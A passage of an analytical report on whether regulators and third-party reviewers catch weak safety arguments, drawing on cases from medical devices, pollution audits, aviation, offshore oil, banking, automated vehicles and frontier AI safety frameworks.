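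Symplicity, a catheter made by the American company Medtronic, shows how much that standard can matter. It destroys nerves near the kidneys to lower blood pressure. European patients could have the treatment from 2010, but the FDA would not approve it without better evidence, so researchers ran a trial on 535 patients, a third of whom received a sham procedure. Blood pressure did not fall significantly more in the treated group. Medtronic blamed the trial's design, ran new trials, and won FDA approval for a later version in 2023. The American requirement exposed a weak argument and led the company to produce a stronger one, but it also delayed the treatment for American patients by years.

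Researchers can rarely compare the arguments directly, because European files are confidential. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, studied 27 heart devices with new CE marks, but had to use Austrian assessments as a substitute for the evidence that notified bodies had seen. An earlier team asked the makers of 192 devices that had drawn official safety alerts in Britain for details including the clinical data behind their approval. Only four makers supplied the data, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email from a notified body that refused to share clinical data. The email described the notified body as "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer". The manufacturer is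 in fact the client, but the notified body was open about putting the manufacturer's interests first.

### What the 2017 regulation changed

After the PIP scandal, the European Commission introduced measures in 2013 calling for notified bodies to make unannounced inspections, check product samples and employ qualified staff, as CMS describes. The Medical Device Regulation followed in 2017 and began to apply in 2021.

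The regulation set stricter conditions for notified bodies and had expert panels double-check their work on some high-risk devices. It required manufacturers to publish a summary of the safety and clinical evidence for implants and other Class III devices. It also made it harder for manufacturers to rely on evidence from another product. In 2003, the American manufacturer Zimmer had a metal hip certified in Europe without providing clinical evidence of its safety, by arguing that it resembled hips already on sale. A company that wants to rely on evidence from a competitor's implant now generally needs a contract for access to the competitor's technical file.

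Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. In 2008 the Commission suggested that the European Medicines Agency take over assessing high-risk devices, but industry and the notified bodies firmly opposed this. Glenis Willmott, who handled the legislation for the European Parliament, told ICIJ that she would have liked to end the direct financial relationship but that this was "not politically achievable".

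Notified bodies have told the European Commission in its regular surveys that manufacturers often submit incomplete applications. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU then extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. The notified bodies' complaint resembles the FDA's finding that most of the 510(k) submissions it queried had basic faults, so a reviewer that the manufacturer pays can evidently send files back too. But the notified bodies were responding to criticism of their own delays, and the surveys rely on what they reported.

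The backlog may also have made certifiers stricter. A notified body with a long queue has little reason to fear losing a customer, and a manufacturer that leaves may have to wait at the back of another queue. The shortage would then have weakened the incentive to be lenient, but it would also have delayed good devices as well as bad ones.

### Evidence for radiology software

AI software that reads medical scans needs a CE mark too. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology: 100 commercially available products and their scientific evidence* (2021), van Leeuwen and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies of 100 CE-marked products and found none for 64 of them. Only 18 products had evidence of any effect beyond technical performance and accuracy, such as changing doctors' decisions or improving patients' health.

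Antonissen and colleagues repeated the search in 2025, covering studies up to March 2023. Of the 173 products by then, 66 per cent had at least one peer-reviewed study, up from 36 per cent. The share with evidence of an effect beyond accuracy rose from 18 to 31 per cent. Researchers independent of the vendor wrote slightly under half of the papers, about the same share as before.

A manufacturer that published no evidence may still have shown unpublished tests to its notified body. Under the old rules, makers of some diagnostic software could assess their own products, but the 2017 regulation moved most such software into classes that need a notified body. That change may have encouraged vendors to run more studies. However, many products were still on sale under the old rules in early 2023, and hospitals had their own reasons to ask for evidence before buying.

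### What happened when Indian auditors stopped working for their clients

The best evidence on payment comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year. The audit team visited the plant three times, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the board could decertify dishonest auditors.

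Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly 480 dollars) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors apparently often saved money by skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board on 473 plants. They randomly selected about half for a new system with four parts:

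- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

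The remaining plants chose and paid their auditors as before. Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports from both groups with independent measurements.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. Their readings were often just below it. For airborne particles, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings at the same plants. The engineers found 59 per cent of plants over the limit, while the auditors reported 7 per cent.

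The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. If auditors never wrongly failed a plant, about two in three readings reported as within the limit were true under the old system, and about nine in ten under the new one.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants they were assigned to than at the plants that hired them. The same firms behaved differently when their income did not depend on pleasing the plant, so the difference did not arise just because more honest firms joined the new scheme.

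About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from accurate reports. The board seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it imposed its harshest penalties in more than 70 per cent of cases where readings were over ten times the limit.

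The size of this reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests the bonus helped. Central payment alone might have achieved little, because an unchecked auditor can take the higher fee and still invent the numbers. With random assignment alone, a plant could still bribe its new auditor.

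The pollution board approved the reforms in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines require random assignment.

### Could the same design work for safety arguments?

An engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring again the following week, but a safety argument has no right answer readily available to check against. The two reviewers in the study by Greenwell and colleagues, for example, mostly marked different faults in the same pages. If a regulator paid certifiers to agree with a second reader, it might mostly reward them for guessing what that reader would think.

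The regulator could instead plant errors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. The fictitious hip was an improvised test of this kind. A regulator could routinely send certifiers realistic files with known flaws, such as a missing test or a conclusion that the data contradict, and take business away from those that kept missing them. This would catch certifiers that don't read carefully, but it would be less useful against mistakes nobody has thought of, like the boron problem in NuScale's reactor.

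Random assignment also has a drawback when the product is complicated. An auditor can learn to sample waste water in a day, but a reviewer may need months to understand a new device or AI model. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn about a client. Changing who pays an honest reviewer also won't help them understand a safety argument that is beyond their expertise. This mattered less in Gujarat, where the auditors mostly needed a reason to report what they could already measure.

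### When a regulator inspects the auditors

Financial auditing offers evidence on a milder reform, in which the client still chooses and pays the auditor but a regulator checks the auditor's work. The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board also oversees foreign firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, but some countries, including China, refused for years to let its inspectors in. Foreign auditors with similar clients therefore faced different risks of inspection depending on where they worked.

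In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors whom the board could inspect with auditors whom it could not. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections became possible.

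Later studies support this. Krishnan, Krishnan and Song (2017), in *PCAOB International Inspections and Audit Quality*, found that foreign companies' financial reporting improved after the board inspected their auditors. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) found improvements even among the inspected auditors' clients that had no American listing, whose audits the board had no authority to examine. Inspections seem to have changed how the audit firms worked in general, not just on the audits they expected the board to inspect.

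Governments did not decide at random whether to admit American inspectors, so this evidence is weaker than the Indian experiment. The measures are also indirect, because an auditor who fears an inspector could issue more warnings just to be safe, and a company's accounts can look smoother or rougher for reasons unrelated to its auditor. Still, the results suggest that a regulator can get better work from paid reviewers without changing who pays them, if it inspects their work. Europe's national authorities already supervise notified bodies, but they did not stop the certifiers in the fictitious-hip investigation from advertising their leniency.

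### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses conformity assessment for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, test for accuracy, arrange human oversight and write technical documentation, much as device makers do. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules.

Most stand-alone high-risk systems won't need an outside reviewer before they go on sale. A company that sells software for sorting job applications or marking exams will assess it internally, sign a declaration and add the CE mark. National authorities can demand the documentation later.

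Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, are the main exception. A developer can assess such a system itself only if it fully applies the official European standards or specifications. Otherwise, including when none exist, it needs a notified body. For systems that the police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

AI that is part of a product with its own safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual procedure. It generally counts as high-risk only if the product already needs an outside assessment, so a notified body is normally involved.

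None of these obligations applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them shortly before the first were due, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for employment, education, migration and similar uses | The developer | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
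| Stand-alone biometric systems | The developer if it fully applies the standards, otherwise a notified body or public authority | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws | Usually a notified body | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the standards they were supposed to follow. The wait could improve the first documents if it gives developers and reviewers a clearer idea of what counts as good evidence. Once standards for biometric systems exist, a developer that applies them in full can avoid review by a notified body, so the quality of the standards will matter more than that of the certifiers.

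Developers that do need a notified body for a biometric system may choose any qualified one, and will pay it. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent and competent, but it does not assign them at random or pay them from a central pool. Researchers may be able to compare biometric systems that developers assessed themselves with similar ones that a notified body assessed, but not before December 2027, and they will need technical files that the Act does not require developers to publish.

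## What do safety documents look like when the regulator is lenient or captured?

Unlike notified bodies, government agencies do not depend on applicants for business, yet some have approved very weak safety documents despite having full power to refuse them. After a disaster, investigators can often obtain both the company's and the agency's records, so outsiders can find where the argument failed and who might have noticed.

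Safety documents examined after disasters are a biased sample, because nobody holds an inquiry into a weak document for a product that never failed. They show how a weak argument can win approval, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### BP's plan for an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico

US law required BP to have a spill response plan for its wells in the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, approved BP's nearly 600-page plan in 2009. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a spill that lasted 87 days.

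BP's plan listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the region's sensitive wildlife, though none of them lives in the Gulf. The national commission that investigated the disaster reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that BP had copied about half of the appendix on natural resources from federal websites, apparently without checking whether the material applied to the Gulf. The plan also listed a wildlife expert who had died in 2005.

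The errors in the plan's wildlife list mattered less than the flaw in its central claim, that BP and its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The plan put the worst case for an exploratory well at 250,000 barrels a day, so BP appeared to have about twice the capacity it needed. The well released oil at about a quarter of that worst-case rate, yet skimming vessels recovered only about 3 per cent of it.

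Federal rules help explain the gap, because they allowed companies to calculate a skimmer's daily capacity as 20 per cent of the manufacturer's rated pumping rate. That rate measures how fast the machine moves liquid that has already reached it. At sea, oil spreads into thin, broken patches, and a skimmer is usually limited by how much oil it encounters. BP's figure could therefore follow the official method without supporting the claim that the company could handle a large spill.

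In June 2010, members of Congress compared BP's plan with those of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. The same contractor had prepared all five, and much of the text was identical. Three of the other companies had also promised to protect walruses. The MMS had approved every plan, so a lapse by one official is unlikely to explain the approvals.

A lack of expertise doesn't explain it either, since a reviewer needs no training to question a spill plan that mentions walruses in the Gulf of Mexico. There was some evidence of capture at the agency. Government investigators found that staff at one of its Gulf offices had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from oil companies, and that one inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. But those inspectors did not approve spill plans. The agency also collected billions of dollars in oil revenue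 for the government, which gave its managers a reason to avoid delaying drilling even if nobody bribed them.

The MMS was therefore lenient, probably because its officials saw the plan as a formality, and capture may have encouraged that attitude. The government later split the agency to separate revenue collection from safety. Hiring more people to read plans in the same way would have achieved little. A surprise drill in rough water would have tested BP's claim better than another reading.

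### Open hazards on the Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

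The aircraft had a safety case, which military regulations had required since 2002. BAE Systems, a defence company, prepared most of it. A project team at the Ministry of Defence was responsible for checking and finishing it, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. According to the review's summary, which Parallel Project Training reprints, BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both groups.

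A safety case can support the claim that an aircraft is acceptably safe only if someone has dealt with each serious hazard. For many of the hazards that were still open, BAE had only recommended further work. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team and QinetiQ both signed off the work, although QinetiQ's representatives had not read any of BAE's reports. The project team later classified the hazard that proved fatal as "Tolerable".

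Many people assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. But even 30 years without such a fire, at a constant level of risk, would only rule out rates above about one fire every ten years. The risk had probably grown. Engineers had added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989, and the RAF flew the ageing aircraft harder from the late 1990s. In November 2004, a hot air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

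*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, and that the project team accepted it during a PowerPoint session. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base did not help write it, and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors then checked that the writers had followed the right process.

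BAE misled the project team, but the team could have found the open hazards by reading the reports. The team lacked time and attention more than expertise. The ministry was going through years of cuts and reorganisation and aimed to reduce costs by 20 per cent in five years. The project team gave the safety case to a fairly junior employee without proper supervision.

The ministry was also checking the safety of aircraft that it owned and needed to fly, which created a conflict of interest similar to capture by industry. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent military airworthiness authority, and the government set one up in 2010. He also wanted the documents to be shorter and to be written inside the armed forces or the regulator, with help from crews and mechanics. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Writing them in-house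 should bring in people who know the aircraft, but a regulator that writes a risk case will need someone else to challenge it.

### The 737 MAX and the four-second assumption

The flaw in Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX was much harder for the regulator to find, partly because Boeing had evidence that the regulator lacked. One of these airliners crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly.

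Boeing's argument about MCAS went roughly as follows:

1. If MCAS activates by mistake, the pilots will recognise the problem and start correcting it within about four seconds.
2. An unintended activation in normal flight is therefore a "major" hazard, not a catastrophic one.
3. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with once in a billion for a catastrophic one.
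4. MCAS can therefore rely on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

The later steps depend on the first, and Boeing had evidence against it. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic", CBS News reported. Boeing mentioned this in six internal documents over several years but did not tell the FAA or its customers. The result disproves the claim that a trained pilot can be relied on to respond in four seconds, and it gave Boeing a good reason to test more pilots, though one slow pilot is not enough to estimate how often ordinary crews would fail.

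Boeing's four-second figure came from federal guidelines, according to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers. The NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, found that the FAA's guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions, but the FAA had not clearly told them to consider what happens when several alarms go off at once. On the flights that crashed, the pilots faced several alarms and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

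The day before the first 737 MAX crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit worked out what was wrong and told the crew which switches to use, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Recovery was therefore possible, but a safety argument holds only if nearly every crew would recover without a third pilot's help.

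The assumption became more dangerous as Boeing changed the software, because an argument that might have been sound for the original MCAS now covered a much more powerful system. Engineers first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed and then extended it to low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit on how far a single activation could move the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface on the tail, from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reports that Boeing did not consistently update its hazard and safety assessments to reflect these changes.

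MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it, which the FAA (2021) listed as a separate safety issue. On the first flight that crashed, it did so more than 20 times. If a crew had a 99 per cent chance of countering each activation, independently of the others, it would have only an 82 per cent chance of countering 20 in a row.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's checks were adequate. It did not object to delegation itself, which regulators around the world use. The documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete function, and the relevant information was scattered across many of them. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilots' manual during certification, so the FAA board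 that set training requirements was not fully aware of MCAS.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, as AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports. The process let Boeing certify the 737 MAX as a modified version of a 1967 design. It focused on the parts that had changed and did not require an analysis of how they all worked together.

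It is unclear whether Boeing had captured the FAA or outmatched it. The House committee's Democratic staff blamed "regulatory capture". They found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (quoted in Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020). But the best-known examples concerned rudder cable protection on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on another Boeing model. The experts had not understood the danger of MCAS, so they gave managers no warning to overrule.

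When the FAA originally approved MCAS, it was mainly outmatched. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, and some of its engineers had little experience with key parts of the aircraft. The obvious remedies are more specialists and a legal duty to disclose test results that contradict the developer's safety claims. In December 2020, Congress imposed a duty to disclose safety-critical information.

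The FAA's behaviour after the first crash is harder to excuse as ignorance. In November 2018, it ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for the fault but let the aircraft keep flying. The next month, an FAA analysis estimated that without a software fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency expected Boeing to supply the fix soon, and until then it again relied on pilots responding correctly. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash.

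This may have been poor judgement about how long it was safe to wait. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee later concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again. If they were right, Boeing was influencing the evidence for an assumption that had already failed, when everyone knew how much depended on it. Hiring more engineers would not solve that problem unless the FAA also protected its experts, and the Boeing employees who act for it, from pressure to reach a convenient answer. In a later audit, the Department of Transportation OIG still could not tell whether the FAA's oversight would identify the next serious hazard at Boeing.

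### Banks that estimate their own risk

Bank lending provides a much larger sample. Banks predict how many of their borrowers will default, and researchers can check thousands of these predictions against actual defaults after a few years, without waiting for a disaster.

Banks must fund part of their lending with their own capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers don't repay. The international rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate this amount with their own risk models if a supervisor approved the models. Banks could therefore reduce the capital they needed by underestimating risk. Under the Basel II formula, with standard assumptions about losses and loan length, a bank needed about €7.4 million of capital for a €100 million loan if it put the borrowing company's yearly chance of default at 1 per cent, but only about €5.6 million if it put the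 chance at 0.5 per cent.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, compares German bank loans whose capital requirements were based on the banks' own models with loans that still had fixed requirements. The comparison was possible because the banks moved their loans to the model-based system in stages. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the model-based system also defaulted more often than the others, although the banks held less capital against them.

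An honest model can be wrong, especially around a financial crisis, but the banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier. If so, they used one estimate of the risk to set prices and gave their supervisor a lower one. The gap between the two is close to a direct measurement of how much a firm will understate risk in a safety argument when the reviewer cannot easily check it.

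The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014 and re-examined their models, most of which national supervisors had already approved. By 2021, 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks had found more than 5,800 deficiencies. As a result, the banks' risk-weighted assets, the adjusted total that determines how much capital they need, rose by about 12 per cent, or €275 billion. At the basic requirement of 8 per cent, the banks needed €22 billion more capital.

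Some of these deficiencies probably arose because the ECB wanted to apply one interpretation of the rules across countries that had used several. The total also gives a minor gap in the records the same weight as a badly biased estimate. The rise in capital requirements is more informative, because it suggests that the errors had, on balance, favoured the banks. The ECB still concluded that banks could keep using their own models.

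The national supervisors probably lacked the resources to check so many complex models. They may also have been reluctant to raise costs for their own country's banks. Neither the German study nor the ECB's review can separate these explanations, because the ECB had both more resources and more distance from national interests. Behn, Haselmann and Vig concluded that simpler rules might work better. International regulators partly agreed in 2017, when they decided that a bank's models could not reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard formulas would give. This floor limits what a bank can gain from a weak argument even if the supervisor never finds the flaw.

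### Do safety cases invite weak arguments?

Among these documents, only the Nimrod's was formally a safety case. Its failure became central evidence in a dispute over whether regulators should ask for safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the format encourages confirmation bias, because an engineer who sets out to show that a system is safe may stop looking for ways it could fail. She also pointed out that few rigorous studies had tested whether safety cases worked, and wrote that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates.

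Leveson's paper appeared while Americans were debating whether to adopt safety cases for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Peter Wilkinson, who had helped develop the British and Australian systems for offshore safety cases, replied within weeks. He objected that Leveson gave no source for the claim about accident rates, and that British data from the North Sea did not support it. He added that the Nimrod's safety case came from a seriously flawed system and was a poor guide to other safety cases.

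Wilkinson was right that the accident claim needed a source. But the British figures he cited cannot show that safety cases reduced accidents either, because they began in the late 1990s, several years after offshore safety cases became compulsory. He accepted that accident rates cannot settle the question because major accidents are too rare and have too many causes.

He also accepted that confirmation bias was a problem, but argued that a capable regulator was the remedy. British and Australian regulators, he wrote, challenged companies' arguments vigorously and had better pay and status than their American counterparts. On this view, the Nimrod's safety case failed because nobody challenged it. This is plausible, but it makes the value of a safety case depend on having a capable regulator, which is the hardest part of the system to guarantee. Britain's railways had an outside regulator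 at the time of the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, yet a former railway inspector, quoted in Haddon-Cave's speech, told the crash inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Wilkinson's best evidence is about what companies did before any regulator read their work. In *Safety Cases: Success or Failure?* (2002), he described an oil company that noticed, while writing a safety case for a 1970s platform, that long stretches of pressure relief pipe had no emergency shutdown valves. It spent about £6 million on modifications. Another company, which knew the new rules were coming, built separate living quarters and connected them to the main platform by a 70-metre bridge, a length it chose by predicting the effects of a ruptured pipe.

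These look like cases of anticipation, but Wilkinson chose them, and he had worked for the regulator. The companies had also just seen 167 men die on the Piper Alpha platform, and might have made some of the changes without being required to write anything. A 1995 Aberdeen University study also found that the regulations had made companies pay more attention to risk and manage it better, but there too the effect of the regulations is hard to separate from that of the disaster.

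Wilkinson also gave an example that supports Leveson. The main gas pipeline on one platform ran beside the living quarters. The company used a numerical risk assessment to argue that no changes were necessary, but the result depended on failure rates that might not apply to such unusual equipment. Experienced engineers disagreed, and the company eventually strengthened the blast walls and pipe supports and added an automatic pressure-release system.

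This kind of bias may not be limited to safety cases. In 2014, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked on a mailing list for safety engineers why the people who approve civil aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf did not suffer from it "in spades". The 737 MAX later made his question look prescient. Boeing kept an assumption that its own test had contradicted, although it was showing that its aircraft complied with regulations rather than writing a safety case.

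A safety case might have made that assumption easier to notice. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* argues that people can overlook a weak argument when nobody has to write it down, as could happen with infusion pumps. If Boeing had set out on one page the four steps of its argument, from pilot response to the use of a single sensor, a reviewer could have asked for the evidence behind the first step. But Boeing could have left the unfavourable test off that page too. Reviewers can also miss problems that are written down, as the Nimrod's reviewers did with hazards that the documents marked as unresolved.

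Hobbs (2015) says in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. If that is right, asking developers to be more objective will not be enough, and someone else has to try to prove the system dangerous. Sujan and colleagues suggest a less ambitious use for safety cases in healthcare, with hospitals writing them to set out their risks rather than to prove to a regulator that those risks are acceptable. Hospitals would then have less reason to hide bad news, but the regulator would lose the power to demand something better.

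Some of the people who developed safety cases now accept that the method needs proper testing. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins of the University of York call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main review of their effectiveness relied on existing literature and on what practitioners said about their own work. Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms, such as that engineers write safety cases only once a system is finished, but they take confirmation bias seriously. They think it is more useful to ask whether the same money and effort would achieve more if spent on something else, such as following detailed technical standards. They consider "do safety cases work?" the wrong question, because researchers have not answered it for most other safety activities either.

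A controlled experiment would be very expensive, and no company is likely to run two complete safety programmes for the same system. Habli and colleagues instead propose that researchers observe engineers at work and compare rival theories of how safety cases affect what they do. For example, if writing the argument helps engineers discover hazards, as Wilkinson believes, researchers should find them changing the design while they write. If safety cases help mainly by giving a regulator something to criticise, most of the changes should follow the regulator's questions. If Leveson is right, engineers should spend many hours on the document and change very little.

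## How good are safety documents that nobody has to approve?

When nobody has to approve a safety document, the developer decides what to include and whether to publish anything, whereas even a lenient regulator usually decides what a developer must submit. The US government has invited developers of automated vehicles to publish such documents since 2017, and frontier safety frameworks were also voluntary at first.

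### Self-assessments for automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asks companies that test automated vehicles to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment. Its guidance names 12 areas to cover, such as how the vehicle detects objects and what it does if the driving system fails. Companies choose their own format and need not reveal proprietary information. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that a company needs about 600 hours to write one, or 15 weeks' work for one person. The reviewers of NuScale's first reactor spent more than 400 times as long on their review.

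NHTSA lists the documents on its website but does not evaluate them. In FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, Ensar Becic of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out that NHTSA's guidance also gave companies no way to measure whether they had met its safety goals. He said some of the documents "are quite detailed and technical, while some are marketing brochures." This is one expert reader's impression, not a systematic score.

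In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had an inadequate safety culture, and it listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor. NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments mandatory and check whether each company's safeguards were adequate. It also urged Arizona to have experts evaluate a company's plans before granting a testing permit.

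In 2019, the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that only 16 companies had published a self-assessment, although 62 had permits to test in California. By October 2024, NHTSA counted 27 out of 59 companies that had published one, and it knew of none that had fully updated theirs. When the agency proposed to renew the scheme, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety objected that companies did not have to explain how they would share data on crashes and on how much their vehicles drive. Outsiders need both kinds of data to test a claim that the vehicles are safe. NHTSA renewed the scheme without changing the contents, and it remains voluntary.

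Some of the documents have improved. The Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* reports that they have generally included more information over time. Laing's (2020) *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* reports that Uber promised to publish more safety information in an update to its self-assessment in August 2020. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so a respected critic without a veto can sometimes get a company to disclose more. But Uber responded after a death and a public investigation, and most companies will never face either.

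### What AI companies commit to

The largest study of frontier safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used a checklist for each criterion to score companies from 0 to 100 per cent. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". One researcher scored each part, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

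Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. The last column below shows what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company | Best of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
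| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Risk analysis is the group closest to technical quality, because it covers how much risk the company will accept and why its safeguards should keep the risk below that level. Anthropic scored 21 per cent on it, the same as xAI, which tied for eighth overall. Anthropic's lead therefore comes mostly from its scores for safeguards and governance, and the overall ranking is a poor guide to which company reasons best about risk.

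Some criteria defeated almost everyone:

- All 12 companies scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.
- Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10 per cent.
- None scored above 10 per cent on stating the risk it would accept in terms of both severity and probability.
- None scored above 10 per cent on setting a numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as how often an attempt to get round them may succeed.
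- The median score was 6 per cent on measures to stop a model from escaping human control.

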